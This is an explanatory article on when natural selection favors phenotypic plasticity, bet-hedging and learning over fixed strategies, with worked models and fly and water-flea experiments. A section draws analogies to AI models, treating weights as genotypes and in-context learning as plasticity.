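# Evolution of plasticity: when selection favors learners over fixed strategies, in organisms and in AI models

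## What plasticity, learning and fixed strategies are

In evolutionary biology, plasticity is the ability of one genotype to develop or behave differently in different environments. A monkeyflower with the same genes can produce large open flowers or, when the days are longer, small closed ones. A zebra, by contrast, grows stripes wherever it lives. Biologists want to know when organisms that adjust leave more descendants than those that do not, and how the ability to adjust or learn affects a lineage's later evolution. Some researchers have recently begun to use the same vocabulary for AI models, many of which also change their behavior with experience.

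An organism's genotype is the hereditary information it carries. Its phenotype is all its measurable traits, from bone length to courtship behavior. Parents pass on genotypes, but survival and reproduction depend on phenotypes. Fitness is success in leaving descendants. In *Enriching behavioral ecology with reinforcement learning methods*, Frankenhuis, Panchanathan and Barto (2019) note that theorists often define fitness as the long-term growth rate of a lineage, while field biologists usually use a proxy such as survival, number of offspring or energy gained from foraging. Natural selection is the difference in reproductive success between inherited variants. A generation is one cycle from parents to offspring. Evolution is change across generations in how common each inherited variant is, so a single animal develops and may learn but does not evolve.

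Plasticity matters mainly because of this difference in timescale. Evolution lags behind a change in the environment by at least one generation, as Pfennig (2021) points out in *Phenotypic Plasticity & Evolution*. A plastic response happens within a lifetime and can be very fast. A Venus flytrap, for example, closes within 40 milliseconds of a touch to its trigger hairs.

A fixed strategy gives the same response whatever the individual has experienced. No organism is completely fixed, since all of them adjust something, if only the activity of their genes. "Fixed" and "plastic" therefore describe a particular trait over a particular range of environments. Anatomical traits can be more plastic than behavioral ones. Kathryn Chenard and Renée Duckworth, in their chapter of Pfennig's book, note that mammalian skin darkens within hours of exposure to the sun, while individual differences in aggression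 are often stable over time.

### The reaction norm

Water fleas (*Daphnia*), which are tiny freshwater crustaceans, are convenient for studying plasticity because many can reproduce without mating. This lets experimenters raise clones, which share one genotype, in different water. Some of the water has held predators, which give off chemicals called kairomones. *Allelochemical run-off from the invasive terrestrial plant Impatiens glandulifera* describes one such experiment, in which two species of water flea grew longer bodies and longer tail spines in water from their predators' tanks, and one also grew a crest. The water also held alarm chemicals from other water fleas, so the animals being tested may not have been responding to the predators' chemicals alone. The armor protects against attack but has a drawback, which the animal avoids by not growing armor when no predator is about.

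Now draw a graph. The horizontal axis is the level of predator chemicals in the water, and the vertical axis is spine length. Raise clones of one genotype at several levels, measure them and join the points. The resulting line is the genotype's reaction norm: the function that gives the trait the genotype produces in each environment. The German zoologist Richard Woltereck introduced the term in 1909, from his own work on water fleas. If the line is straight, it has the form

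z = a + bE

where z is spine length, E is the level of predator chemicals, a is the spine length in predator-free water and b is the slope. A fixed genotype has b = 0 and a flat line. A plastic genotype has a sloped one.

Emilie Snell-Rood and Sean Ehlman, in another chapter of Pfennig's book, draw three such lines on one graph. Two are flat: a low line for a genotype that never grows much of a spine, and a high line for one that always grows a long spine. The plastic genotype's line rises from the low level and stops a little short of the high one, because an animal that grows armor only when needed may not match one that specializes in it.

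Real reaction norms need not be straight lines. According to *Predator-induced defences in Daphnia longicephala*, many species scale their defenses to the concentration of predator chemicals, which produces a gradual slope. Other responses are switches, as when a female honeybee larva becomes a queen or a worker depending on its diet. Pfennig uses "reaction norm" only for gradual responses and calls switches polyphenisms. Under the wider definition, a switch is also a reaction norm, but with a step in it.

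A sloped reaction norm also doesn't prove that plasticity is beneficial. Poor food stunts growth in most organisms, which makes the reaction norm steep but usually doesn't help them. Selection can make a lineage more or less plastic only if genotypes in the population differ in slope and those differences affect fitness. Geneticists call these differences in slope genotype-by-environment interactions. Individuals also differ in plasticity for other reasons. *Plasticity as a developing trait* cites findings that early experience can shape how strongly an individual later responds to its surroundings.

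### Irreversible change, reversible change and learning

Some plastic changes last for life. Temperature during development determines the sex of many turtles, and later temperatures do not change it. The term developmental plasticity usually refers to irreversible changes like this. Reversible plasticity is the ability to undo an adjustment when conditions change, as when a tan fades in winter. *Reflections on the Role of Differentiation Processes in Forming Behavioral Phenotypes* lists acclimation, activational plasticity and contextual plasticity among its other names.

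*Phenotypic Switching Resulting From Developmental Plasticity* recounts a disagreement among biologists about whether developmental plasticity is irreversible by definition. Some traits are also hard to classify as reversible or irreversible. Walasek, Panchanathan and Frankenhuis (2025), in *The evolution of reversible plasticity in stable environments*, describe a freshwater snail that thickens its shell against predators and can fully reverse the thickening only if the predators disappear early in its development. In the water flea *Daphnia barbata*, individuals that grew armor against tadpole shrimp can lose it again, but individuals that grew armor against a predatory insect cannot. Even in a single animal, the shape of the tail spine reverses more readily than the helmet. It seems best to treat reversibility as a matter of degree and assess it separately for each trait and cue.

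Learning is the acquisition of information, abilities or responses through experience. It is a form of plasticity because one genotype can produce different behavior depending on what the organism has experienced. It differs from the water flea's armor in where the response comes from. Frankenhuis and colleagues point out that a water flea may detect that its pond is full of predators, but it does not discover that armor is the right response. Natural selection has already paired that cue with that response. A stickleback that tries several ways of handling its food and keeps the ones that work has formed the pairing itself, from the consequences of its past behavior.

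In their example, a foraging bird chooses each day of the non-breeding season among several feeding places, and the richest places are also the most dangerous. An inherited policy could list the best place for each level of energy reserves on each day of the season. A bird with such a policy would be plastic, since it would feed in different places when hungry and when full, but it need not learn anything. A learner instead inherits a learning rule, a procedure that turns experience into changed behavior, and uses it to find out by trial which choices work well. The rule itself can be fixed, yet two birds with the same rule and different histories may behave quite differently in the same place on the same day. A learner's reaction norm would therefore need whole histories on its horizontal axis, which makes it impossible to draw in full.

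Trial and error is only one form of learning. Chenard and Duckworth also count habituation, in which an organism stops responding to a repeated, harmless stimulus. By that standard, learning does not require a brain, since slime molds, which normally avoid caffeine, come to ignore it after repeated exposure.

### The counterparts in AI

A language model is a neural network whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights. Training sets the weights, and until recently it was fair to assume that they stayed fixed once the developer released the model to users. *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (Ku, Griffiths and Chan, 2025) uses this assumption to compare language models with water fleas. The weights correspond to the genotype, and the text in the model's current input corresponds to the chemicals in the water. In-context learning is a change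 in behavior that this text causes while the weights stay the same.

They also found a way to measure it. In one of their tasks, a small model saw two labeled images of handwritten characters and had to label a third, which showed the same character as one of the two. It could copy the label from the matching example or use the label stored in its weights during training. They then wrote prompts whose labels were independent of the stored ones, so that the two methods could give different answers. Their score is the error measured against the stored answer, divided by the sum of the errors against both answers. A score near 1 means that the model follows the prompt, and a score near 0 means that it relies on its weights. Much like the water-flea experiment, which keeps the genotype constant and changes the environment, this test keeps the weights constant and changes the prompt to see whether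 the behavior changes.

Only some in-context learning is learning in the stickleback's sense. A model that answers in French because the prompt is in French resembles a water flea responding to a cue. A model that infers an unfamiliar rule from worked examples, or that tries a command, reads the error message and tries another, is building its response from experience. *Enabling Robust In-Context Memory and Rapid Task Adaptation in Transformers* (2025) describes the view that training gives the network a learning algorithm, which then runs on whatever the context contains. On that view, the weights hold the learning rule, while what the model learns with it exists only in the network's temporary activity and is lost once the context is gone.

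Two other kinds of change last longer. Persistent memory consists of notes, tools or records that an AI agent (a model that acts over many steps, often with access to software) writes and later instances of it read, while the weights stay the same. Online weight updating changes the weights, using data from the model's use after release. If weights are the genotype, this rewrites the genotype during life, which animals do not do when they learn. Bacteria come closer with a system called CRISPR, in which they can insert fragments of a virus's DNA into their own and use them to recognize the virus when it returns. Chenard and Duckworth treat this system as a form of memory.

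A model generation is one released model in a developer's series. Other writers use smaller units. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, treat each cycle of improving a model or agent as a generation, and a company might run many such cycles between two releases. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, counts a new generation each time a model trains on its parent's output. The released model is the more useful unit for questions about what users and testers encounter. Testers first encounter it in a pre-release assessment, which tests the model's behavior before release to predict how it will behave in use.

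| Biology | AI | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Genotype | Weights | Weights come from training, and can change after release |
| Phenotype | Behavior in a given context | The same model may write code for one user and poems for another at the same moment |
| Individual | One running instance | Millions of instances can share identical weights |
| Reaction norm | Behavior as a function of the input | The range of possible inputs is far too large to map |
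| Reversible plasticity and short-term learning | In-context learning | It ends with the context |
| Long-term memory | Persistent memory | Other instances can read it |
| Rare (CRISPR in bacteria is the nearest case) | Online weight updating | It alters the counterpart of the genotype |
| Generation | Model generation | Old and new models often stay in use side by side |
| Start of independent life | Release | A developer may use a model internally for months beforehand |
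| Fitness | Continued use, and influence on later models | No agreed measure exists |
| Natural selection | Choices by developers and customers | The choosers have purposes |
| Behavioral test on a young animal | Pre-release assessment | The result may decide whether release happens at all |

The last column contains some serious differences. Developers choose which model to build on and change it deliberately, whereas nobody designs the next generation of water fleas. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Evolvable AI*, distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. A reply, Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), accepts this distinction and bases its argument on it. It argues that evolution need not make AI selfish or dangerous, because the outcome depends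 on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. Commercial models are at present much closer to the breeder scenario, but developers have to sell them, so customers have some influence over which traits are selected.

AI models also differ from organisms in how they are copied. A computer can duplicate weights exactly, so all instances of one released model can have the same weights, the counterpart of a genotype, and selection then has to act between models. Training a new model on an older one's output is less exact. Gilestro found that networks trained this way distort what they inherit, some by spreading probability onto items that were not in their training data and others by concentrating it on the most common items. What one model has learned can also pass directly to its successor as notes, training data or weights. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian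 institute, stressed in its announcement of the *Evolvable AI* paper that such systems could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for useful random mutations. Biological results that assume blind variation, or that assume what an individual learns is lost when it dies, therefore need further argument before they can be applied to AI.

Two questions about AI remain open. The first is whether the choices of developers and customers are selecting, from one model generation to the next, for stronger learning after release, much as some environments select for plastic organisms over fixed ones. The second is how much a behavioral test made before release narrows the range of behavior to expect from a system that keeps learning. Such a test samples a model's behavior with particular contexts, a particular memory and one set of weights, all of which may change in use. According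 to *Selection Is Not Learning* (2026), the same update can also have opposite effects on models that behaved identically before it.

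## When a cue about the environment is worth following

A water flea that grows armor in response to predator chemicals benefits from this plasticity only if the chemicals predict danger reliably enough. How reliable they must be depends on how well the flea would do if it ignored them.

Consider an environment with two states, such as ponds with predators and ponds without, and two phenotypes, each of which suits one state. An organism scores 1 if its phenotype matches the state and 0 if it doesn't. The commoner state occurs with probability p, so the best fixed strategy is always to develop the phenotype for that state, which earns p on average. A plastic organism develops whichever phenotype the cue indicates. Cue reliability, r, is the probability that the cue is correct, so the plastic organism earns r, minus a cost c for the ability to adjust. Following the cue beats the best fixed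 choice when

r − c > p

If predators live in 70 percent of ponds and plasticity reduces an organism's payoff by 0.1, a plastic organism whose cue is right 85 percent of the time gets 0.75, while a fixed one gets 0.70. If the cue is right only 75 percent of the time, the plastic organism gets 0.65, so the fixed one does better.

A cue can be worthless under this rule even if detecting it doesn't lower an animal's score. Suppose a cue is right in 65 percent of ponds of either kind. Among 1,000 ponds, it correctly indicates safety in 195 of the 300 without predators, but wrongly indicates safety in 245 of the 700 with them. An animal that trusted the safe signal would be wrong more often than right, so it does better to grow armor everywhere. A perfect cue raises the average score from p to 1, so selection can never favor using it if detecting it lowers the score by more than 1 − p. That limit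 is 0.5 when the two states are equally common and 0.01 when one of them occurs 99 percent of the time. A fixed strategy can therefore beat plasticity in a nearly constant environment, even when the cue is excellent.

Real payoffs are rarely equal across environments. *The fitness value of information* (Donaldson-Matasci, Bergstrom and Lachmann, 2010) gives an example with wet and dry years. One phenotype has a fitness of 5 in wet years and 1 in dry years, while the other has 1 in wet years and 3 in dry years. The first has the higher average fitness whenever more than a third of years are wet, so it can be the better fixed choice even when most years are dry.

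The rule also assumes that every plastic organism bears the cost c in every environment, but some costs arise only when the organism produces the trait. *The Evolution of Phenotypic Plasticity in Spatially Structured Environments* (Ernande and Dieckmann, 2004) modeled both kinds and found that a cost of maintaining plasticity led to reaction norms that fitted common environments better than rare ones, while a cost of producing the trait did not.

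A cue's reliability, r, can also depend on how many individuals follow it. Lange, Travis and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Trust Who You See?*, simulated juveniles that developed into whichever of two adult forms was more common around them, while the environment alternated between favoring one form and the other. Following the majority worked when selection quickly killed adults of the unfavored form, because the more common form was then usually the favored one. But once too many juveniles did this, the majority form no longer changed with the environment. A fitness penalty for plasticity limited the number of followers, which kept the cue reliable and even widened the range of conditions in which following it was advantageous.

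### When everyone faces the same year

The rule compares averages, which are the right measure if each individual encounters its own environmental state independently of the others. Bergstrom and Lachmann (2005), in an earlier paper also titled *The fitness value of information*, contrast predation, which mostly strikes members of a herd one at a time, with drought, which strikes them all together. When risk is shared, one bad year hits the whole lineage, so its long-term growth depends on the product of its yearly growth factors.

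Suppose that good and bad years are equally common, and that a plant leaves 2 surviving offspring in a good year and 0.4 in a bad one. Over one good and one bad year, the lineage changes by a factor of 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so it shrinks even though its arithmetic mean is 1.2 offspring a year. Its growth rate per year is the geometric mean, the square root of 0.8, or about 0.89. A rival that leaves 1.05 offspring every year has a lower arithmetic mean but keeps growing. If both lineages start with 1,000 plants and live through ten good and ten bad years, the first ends with about 107 and the second with about 2,650.

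Bet-hedging, the rival strategy, gives lower average success but less variation in success across generations. In conservative bet-hedging, a genotype produces a single phenotype that does tolerably well every year. In diversified bet-hedging, it produces offspring of different kinds, so that some of them suit whatever year comes. For example, a second type of plant might have the opposite payoffs to the first, 0.4 in good years and 2 in bad ones. On its own, it would shrink as fast as the first type. But a genotype that produces both types in equal numbers would average 1.2 every year, and so grow by 20 percent a year.

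Desert annual plants are the standard example. A plant that germinates has one chance to reproduce, and in many years too little rain falls. Some seeds therefore wait in the soil for a year or more. The seeds that germinate in a drought are wasted, as Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues note, but the waiting seeds keep the lineage alive.

Hedging is advantageous only under some environmental fluctuations. Scheiner (2014), in *Bet-hedging as a complex interaction among developmental instability, environmental heterogeneity, dispersal*, simulated populations in which genes could make development more random. When the environment varied only over time, randomness hardly increased until the variation exceeded the range of conditions that a single phenotype could tolerate. Beyond that threshold, randomness rose substantially and the population's average fitness fell.

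### Matching the odds

How many offspring of each kind should a hedging genotype produce? The answer is simplest when any mismatch is fatal. Let wet years occur with probability p, and let a fraction x of the offspring have the wet-year phenotype. In wet years these leave w₁ offspring each and the rest die. In dry years the remaining fraction, 1 − x, leave w₂ each. Over a long run of years, growth per generation is

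(w₁x)^p × (w₂(1 − x))^(1 − p)

The payoffs w₁ and w₂ factor out as a constant, so they don't affect the best value of x. What remains is x^p × (1 − x)^(1 − p). Taking logarithms and setting the derivative to zero gives p/x = (1 − p)/(1 − x), so x = p. If 70 percent of years are wet, 70 percent of the offspring should be wet-year types, even if wet years are ten times as productive as dry ones.

This is probability matching, which Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues call proportional betting. With p = 0.7 and equal payoffs, a 70:30 mix achieves about 54 percent of the growth of a lineage that always produces the right type. A 50:50 mix achieves 50 percent and a 90:10 mix about 47 percent. A lineage that produces only the more common type has the highest expected success in any one generation, but it goes extinct in the first dry year.

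The mathematics came from outside biology. *The Physics of Life* (2025) credits J. L. Kelly (1956) with first deriving bet-hedging from information theory. The usual illustration is a gambler who bets all his money, including his winnings, on every horse race. If he always puts everything on the favorite, he eventually goes broke. His money grows fastest if he divides it among the horses in proportion to their chances of winning.

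When a mismatch is harmful but not fatal, the best mix of phenotypes is different. In the example with fitnesses of 5, 3 and 1, hedging increases long-run growth only if the probability of a wet year, p, is between 1/7 and 5/7. Outside that range, a single phenotype grows fastest both in one generation and in the long run. Within it, the best share of offspring with the wet-year phenotype is (7p − 1)/4, or 62.5 percent when wet and dry years are equally common.

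### What a cue is worth in bits

If all the offspring in a lineage receive the same cue before they develop, they should not all follow it in the match-or-die case, because the first wrong cue would kill the entire lineage. The best strategy is for the share of offspring with each phenotype to equal the probability, given the cue, of the state that phenotype suits. If the two states are equally common and the cue has a reliability of 0.85, 85 percent of the offspring should develop the phenotype the cue indicates and 15 percent the other one.

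If survivors leave w offspring each, growth per generation without the cue is 0.5w. With the cue it is 0.85^0.85 × 0.15^0.15 × w, or about 0.655w. The cue therefore multiplies growth by about 1.31. With w = 1.6, a lineage that ignores the cue shrinks by 20 percent per generation, while one that uses it grows by 5 percent. After ten generations, the lineage that uses the cue has about 15 times as many members as the other, if both began at the same size.

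Information theory gives the same growth factor. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits and is the sum of −p log₂ p over the possible states. Two equally likely states have an entropy of 1 bit. When the cue shifts the odds to 85 to 15, the entropy falls to about 0.61 bits. This reduction of 0.39 bits is the mutual information between the cue and the state. Two to the power of 0.39 is 1.31, the factor by which growth increased.

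Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues explain the agreement with an example of ten equally likely environments. Without a cue, a lineage does best by spreading its offspring evenly over ten phenotypes, and a tenth survive. A cue that narrows the possibilities to five carries 1 bit and lets the lineage spread its offspring over only five phenotypes, so a fifth survive. Each bit doubles the number of survivors, whatever the payoffs are.

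A cue that is too weak to change which single phenotype an individual should choose can therefore still help a lineage that is already hedging. Under the simple rule, a free cue with a reliability of 0.65 was not worth following when the more common state had a probability of 0.7. That cue carries about 0.056 bits, so if risk is shared and mismatch is fatal, a lineage that uses it to adjust its proportions of phenotypes grows about 4 percent faster per generation.

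If a mismatch isn't fatal, mutual information is only an upper limit on the cue's value. In the wet-and-dry example with equally common years, a perfect cue carries 1 bit and could at most double growth. It multiplies growth by only about 1.56, because even the wrong phenotype leaves some descendants.

### The speed of change

So far, each year's environment has been independent of the last. Real environments often stay in one state for a while, and when they do, a lineage can hedge by occasionally switching phenotype at random. Kussell and Leibler showed in 2005 that the best switching rates match the rates at which the environment switches. *Nonequilibrium Theory for Adaptive Systems in Varying Environments* (2025) places this result at one extreme, where populations grow very fast compared with the environment's changes. When changes are rare, a population may do better with a few members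 already in the other phenotype than with sensory machinery, which takes resources to maintain all the time but is most useful just after a change.

In *Evolutionary tipping points in the capacity to adapt to environmental change*, Botero, Weissing and colleagues (2015) simulated competition among cue-following, hedging and ordinary genetic change. Each of 5,000 virtual animals lived for five time steps and needed the right amount of insulation for a temperature that rose and fell in a regular cycle. Between runs, the researchers varied the cycle's length in generations and the temperature's predictability, from 0 for a useless cue to 1 for a perfect one. Seven genes controlled an animal's baseline insulation, whether it followed the cue, whether it could readjust after development, and whether animals with its genotype developed at random in one of two ways. An animal without plasticity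 scored 1 if its insulation matched the temperature perfectly throughout its life. Plastic development lowered the score by 0.02, and every later adjustment lowered it by another 0.01.

Botero and colleagues ran each combination 100 times for 50,000 generations, and in most cases all 100 populations evolved the same solution. The table lists the solutions with natural cases that the researchers consider consistent with them.

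| Temperature change | What evolved | Possible natural case |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable, within a lifetime | Reversible plasticity | Hibernation |
| Predictable, somewhat slower | Irreversible plasticity | Lifelong helmets in the water flea *Daphnia cucullata* |
| Unpredictable, a full cycle in each lifetime | Conservative bet-hedging | Cooperative breeding |
| Unpredictable, a cycle of about three generations | Diversified bet-hedging | Bacteria that switch their surface hairs on and off |
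| Unpredictable, very slow | Genetic tracking | Gradual shifts in birds' breeding dates |

The form of bet-hedging that works best depends on how much of a cycle each animal lives through. An animal that lives through a whole cycle meets heat and cold in equal measure, so medium insulation suits it best. If a cycle takes three generations, each animal sees only part of it, and a genotype does better by producing both heavily and lightly insulated offspring. *Phenotypic switching of populations of cells in a stochastic environment* (2017) reached a similar result with equations for bacterial growth, in which slowly changing environments favored a mixture of phenotypes and quickly changing ones favored a single phenotype. In very slow cycles, mutations that change the baseline have time to arise and spread, so the population tracks the temperature genetically, with some delay.

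How well the cue predicted the temperature mattered more than whether the temperature was random. Plasticity evolved under random temperatures when the cue was perfect, but not under a fast, regular cycle when the cue was useless.

The researchers then let population size vary, with a maximum average of 2.2 offspring for a perfectly matched animal, and changed the environment of populations that had already adapted. Populations often survived large changes that left the same solution the best one, but crossing a boundary between solutions was much more dangerous. In one set of runs, predictability fell only from 0.3 to 0.2, which made bet-hedging the best solution for populations that had evolved reversible plasticity. Their numbers dropped at once because the animals kept adjusting to a cue that was no longer worth following, and most of the populations died out.

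Part of the danger is that environments that change fast and unpredictably are hard to live in, even for populations that evolved there. The rest is genetic, because a plastic lineage that has to become a bet-hedger must switch off two genes and adjust most of the others, and a shrinking population produces few of the mutations it needs. Going from reversible to irreversible plasticity takes much less genetic change, and populations usually made that change successfully. The boundaries also depend on the fitness penalties of plasticity. When Botero and colleagues doubled either penalty, plasticity needed a more predictable environment to evolve, so a species with a high penalty may reach a tipping point sooner.

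*Evolution of anticipatory effects mediated by epigenetic changes* (Kronholm, 2022) rebuilt Botero's model with many more genes and sexual reproduction. Plasticity evolved when predictability was at least 0.3 and cycles were shorter than 100 generations, and it was reversible when cycles lasted ten generations or fewer. Kronholm also let parents pass a cue to their offspring through chemical marks on their genes. This evolved when the cue was reliable and the environment changed at a moderate pace, but it always brought a smaller benefit than the offspring's own plasticity. The agreement between the two models suggests that the pattern doesn't depend on Botero's particular genes, but it is weaker support for the rest of the model because Kronholm kept the same regular cycle and straight-line reaction norms. Both models also let a phenotype change in a single step, whereas Walasek and colleagues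 stress that many organisms build their traits gradually.

Evidence from living organisms is mixed. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues report that the best studies find about as much variation in life histories as theory predicts, but it is often hard to tell whether the variation is random or a response to some cue. In the evolution experiment reported in *Evolution of thermal tolerance and phenotypic plasticity under rapid and slow temperature fluctuations* (2022), half of the populations exposed to slow, predictable temperature swings adapted to extreme warmth and the rest to a milder temperature, although such swings should have produced genetic tracking. The researchers consider this closer to diversified bet-hedging, but in diversified bet-hedging one genotype produces varied offspring, whereas here separate populations diverged. They suspect the swings were too large for evolution to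 follow. *Variation in developmental rates is not linked to environmental unpredictability in annual killifishes* (2021) reports a negative result for one possible form of hedging, and notes that most work on plasticity and bet-hedging together has been theoretical.

### Plasticity as a form of bet-hedging

A plastic response to a cue can also serve as a hedge. Scheiner and Holt (2012) found this unexpectedly in *The genetics of phenotypic plasticity. X. Variation versus uncertainty*. They simulated 50 local populations along a gradient, each with a different best phenotype. Some genes had the same effect everywhere, while the effects of others depended on where the animal developed. Plasticity carried no fitness penalty, so only uncertainty could limit it.

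The effect of movement on plasticity depended on whether animals moved before or after selection. If they faced selection where they had developed and moved afterwards, their surroundings during development were a good cue, and moderate or high rates of movement strongly favored plasticity. If they moved before selection, they might develop to suit one place and face selection in another. Movement then made the environment more variable for the lineage but also made the cue less reliable, and plasticity did best when 20 to 40 percent of animals moved.

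Scheiner and Holt then let the best phenotype at each place fluctuate from one generation to the next. In animals that moved before selection, a lot of movement combined with large fluctuations led populations to evolve reaction norms almost twice as steep as the one that would match average conditions along the gradient. The effect was strongest when successive shifts tended to alternate in direction. This result is counterintuitive because the fluctuations made the cue worse, which should have weakened plasticity further.

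Such a steep response matches an individual poorly to its environment, but it helps the lineage. Relatives soon scatter along the gradient and develop in different places. Because they overreact to local conditions, they grow up very different from each other, so a few are likely to fit wherever they end up and whatever the conditions are that year. The differences between places give the lineage the variety of a diversified bet-hedger without any randomness in development.

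*Adaptive and nonadaptive plasticity in changing environments* (2021) reports simulations in which plasticity helped populations survive when successive conditions were similar. When conditions tended to alternate, populations with some life histories had a high risk of extinction unless their plasticity could turn into bet-hedging.

A field biologist who finds a reaction norm that overshoots the local optimum can't conclude that it is a mistake. Scheiner and Holt recommend first measuring how conditions at each site vary over time and how much movement occurs between sites.

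## What kinds of change favor learning

Unlike a water flea, which inherits its response to predator chemicals, a learner has to find out what works, which takes time and involves mistakes. Biologists have long explained learning as a response to changing environments, since an animal in an unchanging world could inherit the right behavior. But an environment can change so fast that whatever an animal learns is soon out of date. Whether change favors learning or makes it useless depends on when the change happens.

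### Between generations and within a lifetime

In 1991 the behavioral ecologist David Stephens proposed separating persistence between generations (how likely offspring are to face the same conditions as their parents) from persistence within a lifetime (how long those conditions last for one individual). In *On the Evolution of Learning*, Bergman and Feldman (1994) summarize his conclusion that learning is advantageous when events change between generations but are regular within one.

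If conditions persist on both timescales, selection has time to build in the right response, and a learner wastes effort rediscovering it. Fruit flies prefer to lay their eggs on fruit containing limonene, a chemical found in citrus, even if they have never encountered it. According to *Origins of Knowledge* (Versace and Vallortigara, 2015), this preference helps protect them against parasitic wasps.

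Selection favors learning when conditions differ between generations but stay the same within each one. An inherited preference is then often wrong, but early experience is a good guide to the rest of life.

If conditions persist neither across generations nor within a lifetime, ancestry and experience are both poor guides, and an animal can do little better than a fixed behavior that works tolerably on average. *Quantifying the Adaptive Value of Learning in Foraging Behavior* (Eliassen, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of an arctic fox searching the tundra in early spring. The carcass of a starved reindeer is a large meal, but foxes come across one so rarely and irregularly that finding one may not help much in finding the next.

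In the remaining combination, conditions change quickly within each lifetime but in the same way in every generation. What an animal learned yesterday is of little use today, but it can inherit a way of handling the pattern, such as a fixed timetable or an unlearned response to a cue like nightfall.

Whether learning beats an inherited preference depends on how long conditions last. Suppose an animal makes 20 choices in its life between two options, and the same option is always right. A learner that tries each option once and then sticks with the right one makes 19 correct choices, or 95%, which beats an inherited preference that is right 80% of the time. But if the right option changes after every four choices and the learner has to try both again each time, it gets only three out of four right, or 75%, and the inherited preference does better.

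Experience can also mislead, for instance when the better feeding place happens to be empty on the day an animal tries it. Let n be the number of choices for which conditions last, r the probability that sampling points to the right option, and q the probability that the best fixed preference is right. The learner does better when

(1 + (n − 2)r)/n > q

When q = 0.8, the learner wins only if conditions last for more than five choices at r = 1, or more than eight at r = 0.9. At r = 0.75, the learner loses however long conditions last.

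A short life has the same effect as fast change, because n can't exceed the number of choices an animal makes before it dies. An animal that makes only four choices would score 0.75 even in a perfectly stable world. Eliassen and her colleagues reported in 2007 that life expectancy changes the value of learning for foragers, which often do much of their sampling early in the season and use the results later.

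Persistence between generations matters because it affects q. If the right option rarely changes from parents to offspring, selection can bring q close to 1, and a learner that has to make mistakes can't match it. If the right option switches every generation, q falls to 0.5, and a learner with reliable experience needs conditions to last for only three choices.

The pattern of change also affects which kind of learning is best. According to *A case for environmental statistics of early-life effects*, an animal whose environment is stable throughout its life should learn early and then largely stop, since further sampling adds little. An animal whose environment changes during its life should give more weight to recent experience and be able to overwrite what it learned before. Fruit fly larvae differ in a similar way. Variation in a single gene makes some of them mobile "rovers" and others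 less mobile "sitters". Rovers have better short-term learning and sitters have better long-term memory. Eliassen and colleagues suggest that these traits may be adaptations to variable and stable environments respectively.

Researchers use the same words for different things, which makes models hard to compare. In Botero's simulations, an environment was predictable if a cue indicated its conditions well. In most models of learning, an environment is predictable if its conditions stay similar for a little while. Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, compared several models, found that the meaning of "change" varied markedly between them, and called for standard measures. In *Risk-sensitive learning is a winning strategy for leading an urban invasion*, a model of learning in birds called grackles, the "rate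 of environmental stability" goes up as the environment becomes less stable. But the model usefully separates this rate from daily noise, in which the right behavior sometimes fails by bad luck. In the formula above, faster change lowers n and more noise lowers r.

### Evolving better learners in the laboratory

Researchers can produce better learners directly, by testing animals and breeding from the best. *Regulatory and sequence evolution in response to selection for improved associative learning* describes an experiment in which female parasitic wasps laid eggs in hosts on a yellow or a blue background. A day later, the researchers let the wasps choose between the two colors and bred only from those that chose the color they had trained on. Learning improved in all four selected lines within ten generations. Wasps can evidently inherit differences in learning ability, but the researchers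 in this experiment selected for learning alone.

Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki instead created conditions in which good learners should leave more offspring. They published the experiment in 2002, and *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster* (Mery, 2003) describes it in full. They kept eight experimental and eight control populations of fruit flies, all descended from flies caught in Basel. In each generation, 150 adults from each population had nine hours to lay eggs on two jellies, one made with orange juice and one with pineapple juice. For the first three hours, one of the jellies in the experimental cages also contained quinine, which flies strongly avoid. The researchers then replaced both jellies with fresh ones without quinine. They bred the next generation only from eggs laid in the last three hours on the fruit that had not contained quinine.

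The experimenters moved the quinine to the other fruit every generation, so a fixed preference for either fruit would be right only half the time. A fly that remembered for a few hours which fruit had been bitter could choose correctly every time. The control populations went through the same alternation without quinine. A fly could also have left more offspring without learning, by laying more eggs on both fruits.

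At first, the quinine had no effect on where flies laid their eggs later. From about generation 15, the experimental flies consistently laid more of their eggs on the correct fruit than the control flies did. When neither fruit had contained quinine, the two groups had the same preferences, so the experimental flies had not evolved a taste for one fruit. They also learned when tested with apple and tomato, which had not been used in the selection.

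Later tests showed that the experimental flies had evolved faster learning and longer memory. A single 45-minute exposure to fruit with quinine changed where they laid their eggs, while the control flies needed 135 minutes for one fruit and 225 for the other. The experimental flies still avoided the fruit three hours after training, whereas the control flies showed no detectable effect after two. With 315 minutes of training, both groups performed equally well, which suggests that quinine was equally unpleasant to both. Mery estimates that by generation 23 the better learning gave the experimental flies a 15 percent advantage in geometric mean fitness under these conditions. However, their larvae competed less well when food was scarce.

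The right fruit alternated in both groups, however, and only the experimental flies had a way to find out which it was. The comparison shows that useful experience can lead to the evolution of better learning, but not how the result depends on the pattern of change.

Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, tested this in fruit flies by independently varying the reliability of experience (r) and how consistently the same action was best across generations, which they called its fixity (q). If conditions last much longer than sampling takes, the formula reduces to r > q, so learning should evolve where experience is more reliable than the best fixed preference. Aimee Dunlap's dissertation, *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009), reports that after 30 generations the combination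 of the two variables determined whether learning or non-learning evolved. This is better evidence for Stephens's account than the first experiment, because the reliability of experience would have made no difference if change alone mattered. Dunlap's laboratory lost its evolved populations when it shut down during the pandemic, according to its website, Cognition on the Wing, so nobody can run further tests on these flies.

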